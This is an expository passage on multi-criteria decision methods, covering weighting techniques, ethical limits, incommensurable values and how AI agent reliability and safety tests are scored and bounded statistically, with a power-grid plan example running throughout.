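In *swing weighting*, the respondent imagines a plan with the worst level on every criterion and says which criterion to improve first. For the grid, this plan costs $70 million and treats the district as badly as plan A does. The respondent may cut the cost to $40 million or raise acceptability to plan C's level. Each change from worst to best is a *swing*. If the respondent chooses cost, the tester asks how much the acceptability swing is worth as a fraction of the cost swing. An answer of 0.92 gives weights of 1/1.92 = 0.52 for cost and 0.92/1.92 = 0.48 for acceptability. With more criteria, the respondent ranks all the swings and compares each with the most valuable one. British government guidance, *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls this step "the critical element" of the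 whole method.

In *trade-off weighting*, the respondent chooses between plans instead of stating a fraction. The tester raises the cost of plan A until the respondent finds it no better than plan C. If that happens at $42.3 million, saving $27.7 million just makes up for the worse treatment of the district, which gives the same weights as before. This method suits people who dislike putting numbers on their feelings, but it may offend those who refuse to put a price on fairness.

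Swing questions can also show that criteria violate independence. If asked how much an increase in disease severity matters, Morton would say that it depends on whether the treatment works. If the tester insists on a number anyway, that number will be meaningless.

The *analytic hierarchy process*, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed, instead compares the criteria two at a time. The respondent says which criterion is more important and by how much, from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme. The answers fill a table in which each entry is the importance of the row's criterion relative to the column's. Here is an invented one:

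| | Reliability | Acceptability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Acceptability | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The answers do not quite fit together. If reliability is twice as important as acceptability, and acceptability twice as important as cost, reliability should be four times as important as cost, not three. The method looks for the weights that best fit the whole table *M*, which are the solution of

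*Mw* = λ*w*

with the largest λ. In this case they are 0.54 for reliability, 0.30 for acceptability and 0.16 for cost, with λ = 3.009.

λ equals the number of criteria, *n*, when the answers are perfectly consistent, and it grows as they become more contradictory. The *consistency ratio* is (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1) divided by the average of the same quantity for random tables, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. The usual rule accepts ratios up to 0.10, and here the ratio is about 0.01. If the respondent had instead called cost twice as important as reliability and left the other two answers unchanged, the answers would form a cycle, with equal weights and a ratio of about 0.43.

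The check detects contradictions but not wrong answers. Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, used the method to weight ten criteria for judging cybersecurity training platforms. They had ChatGPT simulate a panel of four experts and make all the comparisons, and they told it to verify that the consistency ratio was below 0.10. A low ratio under that instruction shows that the model can produce 45 consistent comparisons, but it is no evidence that a real plant engineer would agree with any of them.

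A more basic problem is that the standard question is about importance in general, so respondents would give the same weights whether the plans' costs differed by $30 million or $3 million. A tester can avoid this by asking respondents to compare swings, the differences between the plans on each criterion. For example, the tester can ask how much more valuable it is to save $30 million than to spare the district 16 hours of outages.

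### Why plan B can never win

Let *w* be the weight on acceptability, so that the weight on cost is 1 − *w*. The totals are

- 1 − *w* for plan A,
- 0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.4 for plan B,
- *w* for plan C.

For every value of *w*, either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so plan A or plan C always scores higher than plan B. Yet plan B is non-dominated, since it is cheaper than plan C and more acceptable than plan A.

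A graph shows why no choice of weights makes plan B the winner. With the cost score on the horizontal axis and acceptability on the vertical one, plan A is at (1, 0), plan B at (0.4, 0.4) and plan C at (0, 1). Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The winner is the first plan this line touches as it slides in from the upper right. Plan B's two scores add up to 0.8, so it lies below the straight line between A and C, where the scores add up to 1. The sliding line therefore reaches A or C before B, whatever its slope.

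The halfway point between A and C scores 0.5 on both criteria, which is better than B. If the utility could build half of A and half of C, B would be a poor choice. But a region gets only one grid, and someone who wants neither a very expensive plan nor a very unfair one might reasonably choose B, even though no weighted sum of these scores would rank it first.

This result depends on how acceptability and cost are scored. Plan B would win at some weights if either its acceptability or its cost score were above 0.6. Its acceptability of 0.4 depends on the model's assumption about the judge's errors. Its cost score similarly depends on how savings are valued, and would exceed 0.6 if the first $12 million saved, from $70 million to $58 million, were worth more than 60 percent of the full $30 million saving. A tester should therefore check whether the scores are accurate enough to exclude a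 compromise before discarding it.

A non-linear rule can select plan B even with the original scores. Akay and colleagues mention that such rules overcome this weakness of weighted sums. One of them, the *weighted Chebyshev* rule, looks at how far each plan falls short of the best score on each criterion, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights:

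| Plan | Shortfall on cost | Shortfall on acceptability | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Plan B wins whenever the weight on acceptability is between 0.375 and 0.625. However, the rule considers only the largest shortfall, so a plan with the same cost as B and a higher acceptability of 0.5 would only tie with B at equal weights. Adding a small fraction of the ordinary weighted sum breaks such ties. Choosing between the two rules is an ethical decision, because a weighted sum lets a large saving make up for very bad treatment of the district, while the Chebyshev rule largely prevents this.

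### How a rejected plan can change the winner

Suppose the tester adds plan D, which costs $35 million. The cost scale now runs from $35 million to $70 million, and plan A's cost score falls from 1 to 30/35 = 0.857. If the weights stay at 0.52 and 0.48, the totals change as follows.

| Plan | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.446 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.370 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.48 |
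| D | – | 0.52 |

Plan D ranks first, but the tester then rejects it because it serves only 97 percent of demand. Of the remaining plans, C now ranks above A, although neither has changed, because the same weights imply a different exchange rate between acceptability and money. On the wider cost scale, the improvement in acceptability is worth 0.48/0.52 × $35 million, or $32.3 million, which is more than the $30 million it costs.

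The tester can correct for this by adjusting the weights to keep the exchange rate at $27.7 million. The weight on acceptability then falls to 0.442, and plan A stays ahead by 0.479 to 0.442. But people seldom make the full adjustment. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which weights from direct questions about importance were insensitive to the ranges. Swing and trade-off weights changed with the ranges, but by too little. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) quantifies the adjustment in the same experiments with an index that is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. The index was 0.12 for importance questions, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs.

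A narrow scale also inflates trivial differences. Plans A, B and C serve 99.2, 99.4 and 99.3 percent of demand. On a scale that covers only these three, they score 0, 1 and 0.5 for reliability. With weights of 0.4 each for cost and acceptability and 0.2 for reliability, the totals are 0.40, 0.52 and 0.50, so plan B wins because it serves 0.1 percentage points more demand than plan C. If the scales also cover plan D, which serves 97 percent of demand and so scores 0 for reliability, the other three have almost equal reliability scores and plan C wins. Monat gives a similar example with three cars whose prices differ by at most $200. With a weight of 0.7 on price and a scale that covers only those prices, the cheapest car wins even though the most expensive one is better in every other respect.

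Testers can avoid these problems by fixing the scales before they see any plans. Suppose the cost scale runs from $30 million to $80 million, which covers any plausible plan. Testers who value the improvement in acceptability at $27.7 million must then give acceptability a weight of 0.356. With these weights, plan A beats plan C by 0.515 to 0.485, whether or not plan D is on the list.

Acceptability also needs fixed endpoints, because its 0 and 1 depend on which plans are present. One endpoint could be last year's service, and the other could be service as good as the city's. Morton similarly suggests a "neutral" level and a "good" level as reference points.

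Monat recommends using plain importance weights with fixed scales because people find such weights natural and are reluctant to change them. Fixed scales keep the exchange rate from shifting when a plan is added or removed, but the rate may still be wrong. A respondent who gives acceptability a weight of 0.5 because fairness and money are "equally important" has valued the improvement at $50 million on the fixed scale, perhaps without realising it.

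### Weights from variation between simulations

In Akay and colleagues' military simulations, people make no decisions while the program is running, so the researchers propose calculating the ethical weights from the simulation's own results.

Their premise is that a useful attribute discriminates between options. They argue that an attribute should get a low weight if it varies across situations by about the same amount under every course of action, and a higher weight if it varies a lot under one course of action and little under another, because it then carries more information.

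The calculation starts with the variance of each attribute *r* under each option *m*, taken over many simulated situations. Dividing it by the total for all options gives a share,

*p*(*m*, *r*) = variance of *r* under *m* / sum of the variances of *r* under all options.

The entropy of these shares is *E*(*r*) = −Σ *p*(*m*, *r*) log *p*(*m*, *r*), and the attribute's weight is this entropy divided by the sum of all the attributes' entropies.

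The paper's hypothetical example compares how well an autonomous weapon suits two kinds of operation. *Force protection* stands for the military advantage of attacking, and *proportionality* for how far ethical considerations permit an attack.

| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility in operations 1 and 2 | 15 and 8 | 4 and 10 |
| Variance in operations 1 and 2 | 7.0 and 2.5 | 1.0 and 4.0 |
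| Shares of the variance | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.576 | 0.500 |
| Weight | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Multiplying the average utilities by the weights gives 9.94 for operation 1 and 8.92 for operation 2, so operation 1 ranks first.

These figures contradict the premise. Proportionality has the more uneven variances, 0.20 and 0.80, so it should have the higher weight, but it has the lower one because entropy is highest when the shares are equal. If force protection had the same variance in both operations, its entropy would rise to 0.693 and its weight to 0.58, although under the premise its weight should fall. A formula that matched the premise could divide the entropy by its maximum of 0.693 and use 1 minus the result. The weights would then be 0.38 for force protection and 0.62 for proportionality, and the ranking would reverse, with scores of about 8.2 for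 operation 1 and 9.2 for operation 2.

Another of the paper's formulas is supposed to measure how much more informative one attribute is than the rest. It takes the attribute's entropy and subtracts 1 − *E*(*j*) for every other attribute *j*. With *R* attributes, the result is

*E*(*r*) − Σ (1 − *E*(*j*)) = (sum of all the entropies) − (*R* − 1).

The right-hand side does not depend on *r*, so every attribute gets the same weight regardless of the data. In the paper's case, both results are 0.0767 and both weights are 0.50.

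In a further version, a human expert predicts the shares before the simulation, and an attribute gets more weight the more the simulated shares differ from the prediction. The expert's prediction for force protection (0.7 and 0.3) was nearly right, but the prediction for proportionality (0.1 and 0.9) was less accurate. Proportionality therefore gets a weight of 0.93, and operation 2 ranks first. If the expert had predicted the shares for proportionality exactly, its weight would have been zero. The weights in this version measure how surprising the results are, which is a reason to investigate an attribute but not to treat it as more important.

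Even if the formulas were correct, the main objection would remain that how much a criterion varies is not a measure of its moral importance. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties stay high in every scenario, they contribute less to the decision and should have less weight. But if casualties are equally high under every option, they add the same amount to every total and cannot affect the ranking at any weight, so there is no need to lower it. If one option reliably kills nobody and another reliably kills ten people, casualties vary little between situations under either option, so the premise would give them a low weight even though they should probably determine the choice. Variation also depends on which situations the tester simulates. For a power grid, simulating more ice storms could change the weight on rural outages without changing how important anyone thinks they are.

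Akay and colleagues agree that their weights differ from subjective importance, and they assume that a decision maker has approved each attribute's scale so that its range reflects the attribute's importance. But if the ranges already express importance, the tester can simply add the attributes up, and multiplying them by entropy weights would distort what the decision maker approved. The practical argument for automatic weights is not strong either, because a commander can answer a few swing questions before the simulation starts, and the program can then use the resulting weights in every run without interrupting anyone.

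### The case for explicit weights

Weights that come from people can also be wrong, but if they are published, others can inspect them and object. Marsh and colleagues do this with the weights of the model that had the placebo problem. The kind of medical service, from symptom relief to cure, had a weight of 0.067, and improved safety had 0.070. Taken literally, these weights mean that participants would give up a cure in exchange for a major improvement in safety. Marsh and colleagues doubt that anyone would accept this, but they cannot be sure, because the model did not include a definition of how large the improvement was.

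A language-model judge told to find a fair compromise among all the outcomes also trades money against outages, but nobody can see at what rate. With explicit weights, a resident can see that improving the district's treatment from plan A's level to plan C's is worth $27.7 million in the utility, and can object that this is too little. The resident can also ask who answered the swing questions.

Explicit weights also make it easy to see how much a disagreement matters. Plan C overtakes plan A when the weight on acceptability passes 0.5, which means valuing the improvement at more than $30 million. That threshold is only 8 percent above the utility's figure, and few people can answer swing questions so precisely. The utility should report the threshold along with its ranking, so that residents and engineers can argue about whether sparing the district 16 hours of outages a year is worth $30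 million. Some may object that certain standards should not be averaged with other criteria at any weight.

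## Treating ethical criteria as limits instead of trade-offs

A weighted sum puts a price on everything it includes. At the utility's rate of $27.7 million, plan C's better treatment of the rural district would justify an extra cost of $27 million but not $30 million. Many people reject this reasoning for some wrongs. If the utility owes a patient on a ventilator a working power supply, that obligation does not weaken when cutting the supply would save more money. Also, most of the people who save money are not the people who lose power.

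Zhou and colleagues make the same argument about AI assistants. They write that a breach of privacy should not become acceptable because the answer was helpful. They accept a single score only if the objectives are measurable, share a common scale, stay the same across contexts and may legitimately be traded against each other. The last condition is ethical, so better measurement cannot satisfy it.

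### Three rules that block an offset

The simplest rule is a limit. A reliability limit of 99.0 percent removes plan D, and the choice among A, B and C then depends on the other criteria.

Comparisons alone cannot supply an acceptability limit, so the tester also has to ask residents whether they would accept each outcome. If a resident accepts outcomes that seem better than some threshold *t*, and senses utility with the same error as before, the chance of a yes is

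Φ((*u*(*y*) − *t*) / λ).

With *t* = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the resident accepts plan C 92 percent of the time, plan B 58 percent and plan A 27 percent. Fitting *t* to many such answers places the limit on the same scale as the plans. The utility can then choose the cheapest plan that meets both limits:

| Acceptability limit | Plans that meet both limits | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | A, $40 million |
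| Above 0, up to 0.4 | B, C | B, $58 million |
| Above 0.4, up to 1 | C | C, $70 million |

Plan B ranks first in the middle row, although no weighted sum of the same cost and acceptability scores would rank it first. The published limit should be an outcome, such as 12 outage hours a year, rather than an acceptability score, because the 0 and 1 on the acceptability scale depend on which plans are being compared.

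A limit on an average still lets good results offset bad ones. Nine mild winters with 5 outage hours each and a severe one with 70 average 11.5 hours, which meets a limit of 12. If the residents mean that no winter should exceed 12 hours, the limit has to apply to each winter separately.

A *strict order of priority* ranks plans by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. The philosopher James Griffin called the underlying idea *trumping*: even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* contrasts trumping with Griffin's weaker idea of *discontinuity*. Discontinuity, in which enough of one value outranks any amount of the other, is closer to a limit.

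With acceptability first, plan C wins. This result depends only on the plans' order of acceptability, not on how far apart the model placed them. But it changes with the order of the criteria. With reliability first, plan B wins because it serves 0.1 percentage points more demand than C, and with cost first, D wins. When acceptability comes first, strict priority would also choose a $700 million plan over plan C if residents found it even slightly more acceptable. Treating small differences as ties avoids this, but can make the choices circular, as happened with the grid instruction.

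The third rule is a limit that can be broken only in emergencies. Philosophers call the corresponding moral view *threshold deontology*. Suppose the limit of 12 outage hours applies unless meeting it would add more than $100 million to the cost. Plan B costs $18 million more than plan A, so the limit applies and plan B is chosen. The limit would still apply if the cheapest plan that met it cost $90 million more than plan A, whereas under a weighted sum every extra dollar counts against a plan. During an ice storm, however, the operator may have to disconnect the district for 30 hours to save the whole regional grid, and then the limit no longer applies.

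Someone has to decide whether an emergency exists. Zhou and colleagues include handing a decision to a person among the actions a system can choose. Designers could require a planner to stop and get an operator's permission before it breaks a limit, which would also leave a record of who approved the exception.

### A reliability score that leaves safety out

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) averages three dimensions of an AI agent's reliability and treats the fourth, safety, as a separate limit. The four dimensions come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Consistency* means behaving the same way when a task is repeated, *robustness* means coping with changed conditions, and *predictability* means that an agent's stated confidence matches its results. *Safety* here means only that failures do limited damage.

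They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics. The overall score uses eight of them:

| Metrics | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed, averaged over tasks | 4 successes in 5 runs: 0.36 |
| Trajectory consistency (two metrics) | Similarity between runs in the types of action taken and in their order | Identical runs: 1 |
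| Resource consistency | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation of costs such as time or money divided by their mean | *v* = 0.5: 0.61 |
| Robustness to tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests (three metrics) | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 72% instead of 80%: 0.90 |
| Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where success is 1 and failure is 0 | 90% confidence in a failed task: 0.19 |

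The two trajectory metrics are averaged first. Consistency is then the average of its outcome, trajectory and resource parts, and robustness is the average of its three metrics. Predictability is the Brier score alone. Rabanser and colleagues report two further metrics of predictability separately: calibration, which checks whether tasks given 80 percent confidence succeed 80 percent of the time, and discrimination, which checks whether successes get higher confidence than failures. The overall score is

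*R* = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

The formulas try to separate reliability from ability, so an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect 1 for outcome consistency.

The last two metrics concern safety. *Compliance* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. *Harm severity* looks only at the tasks with a violation. Each of these tasks gets the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity, and the metric is 1 minus the average weight. Together they give

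safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity),

which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of *R* because averaging would hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions and causes severe harm in 1 percent of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, and the average of all four dimensions would be 0.8475, compared with 0.85 if it never caused any harm. That difference is easy to miss, so Rabanser and colleagues treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

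However, the safety score itself trades off high-severity violations against low-severity ones. An agent with high-severity violations in 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with low-severity violations in 4 percent. Under a limit on this score, four wrong entries would count the same as one deleted database. A tester who does not accept this needs a separate limit on high-severity violations.

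The language model GPT-4o judges safety by reading the record of each run. For a simulated airline's customer service, it checks compliance with rules such as verifying a customer's identity and refunding the correct amount, and it must quote evidence for any violation. It also rates the severity of errors from 0 to 10, using a separate prompt that defines 6 to 8 as "high" and gives exposure of personal data as an example. But ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 count as medium when converted to weights, so a leak of personal data would usually get a weight of 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the judge raises reliability concerns of its own, and list human-validated safety metrics as future work.

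The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline requests from τ-bench. The study excluded 24 other airline requests because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the research questions. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Most handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when a request was merely reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, but models got better at telling likely successes from likely failures only on the airline tasks. The newest models broke far fewer safety rules. Most violations were of low or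 moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels for safety and consistency before deploying an agent, but they don't specify those levels. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, turn this idea into a draft procedure for banks. Before any run, the tester sets minimum results, called floors. An agent that misses a safety floor is not approved, however good its average is, and there is no composite score. They apply similar reasoning to the quality of evidence. A profile has four parts, including what the agent may do and what controls contain it, and its overall level of assurance is that of the weakest part.

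### What a clean test record proves

A limit is only useful if a tester can show that a system meets it. Suppose that the planner breaks the limit with probability *p* on a randomly drawn day. The chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If 300 tests produce no violation, the upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 1 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this calculation, the *rule of three*, to safety tests of AI models. Medical statisticians popularised the rule in 1983. The tests must be a random sample, not cases from an adaptive search.

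The calculation also assumes that the judge notices every violation. Chen and colleagues give the general relation between what a judge reports and what is true:

reported rate = share of violations caught × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

If the judge misses 30 percent of violations and raises no false alarms, the reported rate is 0.7 times the true rate. A clean record then bounds the reported rate at 1 percent and the true rate at about 1.4 percent (1 percent divided by 0.7). False alarms would only make a clean record less likely, so the bound would still hold.

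| Highest violation rate allowed | Clean tests needed, perfect judge | Clean tests needed if the judge misses 30% | Violations per 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42,795 | 1 |

The last column is the rate multiplied by the number of uses, which is how *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) translates test results into expected incidents. A bound of 1 percent still allows 100 violations in 10,000 uses.

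The tester can learn the judge's miss rate only by comparing its verdicts with people's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a set of cases with human labels, but the estimate from such a set is itself uncertain. If the judge catches 14 of 20 known violations, its true catch rate could be as low as 49 percent, which would raise the bound from 1.4 to 2 percent.

Without human labels, a clean record may prove nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge had often flagged such problems. However, its scoring sheet covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes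 about shopping carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The check that could block the agent did not use these scores, only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. If a check cannot detect a certain kind of violation, the true rate of that violation could be as high as 100 percent, however many tests the agent passes.

Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Kaur adjusts for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tests in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a clean record on all of them would have a bound of 2.3 percent. If ρ were 0.5, they would count as about 43 independent runs, and the bound would be roughly 7 percent.

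Requiring a perfect record also means rejecting many good systems. A planner with a true violation rate of 0.5 percent, half of what the limit allows, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 tests without a violation. A tester who plans from the start to run 473 tests can allow one violation and still get the same 1 percent bound. Adding tests only after a violation appears would weaken the guarantee.

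The evidence also becomes outdated when the system changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires any reliability claim to include a definition of failure, the operating conditions and the evidence. It also calls for retesting the affected parts when a developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools. A planner updated monthly could need hundreds of new tests every month.

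### Objections to limits

Economists often object that every limit implies a price. A utility that chooses plan B to meet a limit of 12 outage hours pays $18 million more than for plan A, so it has implicitly valued the improvement at $18 million or more. The amount of testing also implies a judgment about how much worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. In Kaur's analysis, a tester should approve a system once the odds that it is unsafe are below the harm of a needless delay divided by the harm of approving an unsafe system. Suppose that "unsafe" means a violation rate of 1 percent, "safe" means 0.5 percent, and the tester starts with even odds. After 300 clean tests, the odds that the system is unsafe are about 1 to 4.5, so approval makes sense only if approving an unsafe system is at most 4.5 times as bad as a needless delay. A tester who considers it 100 times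 as bad needs 915 clean tests.

Defenders of limits can accept these figures and still deny that the limit is a hidden price on acceptability. The utility pays $18 million to raise acceptability by 0.4, from plan A to plan B, but does not pay another $12 million to raise it by 0.6, from B to C. The first choice implies a value of at least $45 million per unit of acceptability and the second at most $20 million, so no single exchange rate explains both. The limit reflects what the utility owes the district, and the cost of meeting it depends on which plans are available. That cost is still worth publishing, because if meeting the limit took $500 million, residents themselves might prefer to spend the money on a hospital.

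Another objection is that every plan has some chance of cutting power to a home with a ventilator, so a rule that this must never happen forbids every plan. Ignoring chances below 1 in 1,000 avoids this problem, but it allows 1,000 separate decisions that each carry a 1 in 2,000 chance. Together, those decisions have a 39 percent chance of causing at least one such outage.

The usual remedy is to limit the total risk over a period instead of the risk of each decision. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that target through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, so engineers also have to analyse how parts fail. A limit on total risk gives the planner no reason to reduce risk below the limit, so the tester should still count risk as an ordinary criterion when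 comparing the plans that pass.

Several limits together can also rule out every plan. If the reliability limit were 99.35 percent, only plan B would meet it, and an acceptability limit of 0.7 would then exclude B. The tester should report that no plan passes rather than quietly relax a limit. The utility can then ask the planner for more plans or publicly reconsider the limits.

Finally, someone has to choose the level, and the data can't establish that 99.0 percent is the right one. A limit can also reject a plan over a tiny difference. A plan with 12.1 outage hours fails a 12-hour limit even if it costs $10 million less than one with 12. But choosing a weight also takes judgement, and people can discuss "no more than 12 hours without power" more easily than a weight of 0.48. Fixing the level before the tests, as Hsu and colleagues require, prevents anyone from adjusting it to favour a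 particular plan. The tester can also report how much the level affects the choice. Any reliability limit above 97.0 and up to 99.2 percent excludes only plan D, so setting it at 98 or 99 percent would lead to the same choice.

### When values share no scale

Limits and weights both assume that people can compare acceptability with money, at least at some level. Some philosophers doubt this. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes incommensurable things as lacking "a common measure". In the stricter sense common in this debate, two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

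Joseph Raz gives the example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better, but it does not seem to. A resident might likewise be unable to rank plans A and C, even after plan A became $1 million cheaper.

Raz also discusses people who are offered money to leave their spouse for a month. Many would be indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. But Raz does not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. The argument therefore does not support a strict order of priority, in which fairness outranks any saving.

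Chang agrees that the three usual relations (better, worse and equal) do not cover every case, but argues that such options can still be comparable. In Chang's example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their fields differ too much for them to be equally creative. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and one can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small step in this series could make comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and calls them "on a par".

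Other philosophers explain the same cases without a new relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think one option is better but we do not know which, and others think "better" is vague, like "bald". The difference matters to a tester because more information about the plans could help a resident who does not know which is better, but probably not one for whom the plans are on a par.

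The probit model treats all these cases as equal utility plus random error, and a tester can check whether that fits. Suppose a resident chooses plan A over plan C half the time, and chooses a version of A that is $1 million cheaper over the original 95 percent of the time. Under the model, the resident must then choose the cheaper version over C 95 percent of the time. If the resident chooses it only about half the time, no latent utility fits the answers. People may make fewer errors when two plans are almost identical, so this result would not prove that the plans are on a par. Offering "equally good" and "I cannot rank them" as separate answers would help.

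Public decisions raise the same difficulty. Boot (2017) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's concern that when policies promote different kinds of goods, there seems to be no scale for measuring which contributes more. A choice may still be justified. On one account, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximisation, the chosen option only has to be not worse than any other, so the utility could defend either A or C. Herlitz argues in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* that accepting incommensurability can help combine ethical criteria with a fair decision process. For the grid, the criteria could exclude plan D, and a public hearing or vote could then settle the choice among the plans they leave unranked.

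The tester should not record "I cannot rank them" as a tie or convert it to a score. The report should give the differences between plans in their original units. For example, plan C costs $30 million more than plan A and spares the district 16 outage hours a year. The report should also include how many residents preferred each plan, how many called them equal and how many could not rank them. For each limit, it should list who set the level, the number of random tests, the upper bound on violations and the judge's miss rate.

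Recording the final choice also matters, because a series of defensible choices can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the utility adopts plan A for $40 million, replaces it before construction with a $71 million version of plan C, and later switches to a $41 million version of A. If people cannot rank either version of A against that version of C, each switch is defensible on its own, but the utility ends up paying $1 million more for the plan it started with.

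## Comparing systems without agreed weights

Residents and engineers may agree that outages and costs both matter, yet never agree on how much to spend to avoid an outage or on a limit for either. A tester can still compare plans, but the answer will be less complete or will rest on some other assumption.

### Non-dominated plans

The least controversial step is to discard every dominated plan, but none of the plans in the four-plan example is dominated. Plan D is the cheapest, B serves the most demand, and C treats the district best. Plan A is cheaper than B and C and serves more demand than D, so none of them dominates it.

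This step is safe because anyone who wants lower costs, more demand served and better treatment should accept it, whatever weights they would choose. It uses only the order of the plans on each criterion, so the result is the same whether B's acceptability is 0.4 or 0.9.

This method is safe, but it often settles few comparisons, and fewer still as criteria are added. A plan dominates another only if it is at least as good on every criterion, so each new criterion is another on which the weaker plan might do better. If 100 plans had independent random values on each criterion, about 5 would be non-dominated on two criteria, 14 on three, 28 on four and 44 on five. Conflicting criteria, such as cost and reliability, leave even more plans non-dominated. A developer could therefore keep a poor system from being eliminated by proposing another criterion on which it happens to do well.

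### Trying every set of weights

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* computes the weighted sum for many different sets of weights and reports how often each option wins. "Acceptability" here refers to a share of those sets, not to what residents find acceptable. The two main results, described in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023), are the *rank acceptability index*, which is the share of sets that put an option in a given place, and the *pairwise winning index*, which is the share that put one option above another. If nobody has expressed a preference, analysts usually treat all sets of weights as equally likely.

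For plans A, B and C, with cost and acceptability as the only criteria, the rank acceptability indices are:

| Plan | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| B | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Plan B never wins, because it lies below the straight line between A and C. But it comes last only half as often as either of them, which a list of winners would not show.

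The analysis can also give the average weights under which each option wins, called *central weights*. They appear in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which ranks countries by their AI development and gives the probability of each country taking each position. The weight on acceptability averages 0.25 where plan A wins and 0.75 where plan C wins. A typical supporter of A therefore values the change from A's treatment of the district to C's at $10 million, and a typical supporter of C at $90 million.

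People who cannot agree on one exchange rate may still agree on a range. Suppose everyone accepts that this improvement is worth between $20 million and $35 million. The weight on acceptability then lies between 0.40 and 0.54, and plan C wins for 28 percent of the weights in that range. If the tester instead treats every dollar amount in the range as equally likely, C wins 33 percent of the time. The result therefore depends on whether the tester treats weights or dollar amounts as equally likely, and either choice is an assumption.

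Arcidiacono and colleagues prefer to infer the probabilities from the decision maker's own comparisons, giving more probability to weights close to those that best fit the comparisons. A related method, *robust ordinal regression*, uses no probabilities. One option is *necessarily* preferred to another if it is at least as good under every set of weights that fits the stated preferences. Within the agreed range, A and C are each necessarily preferred to B, but neither is necessarily preferred to the other.

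The weights still depend on the scales of the criteria, even when they are varied. The next table adds another criterion, demand served, and gives the share of weights under which each plan ranks first.

| Plan | All four plans | D excluded, same scales | D excluded, scales refitted to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 42% | 21% |
| B | 4% | 4% | 47% |
| C | 53% | 54% | 32% |
| D | 10% | – | – |

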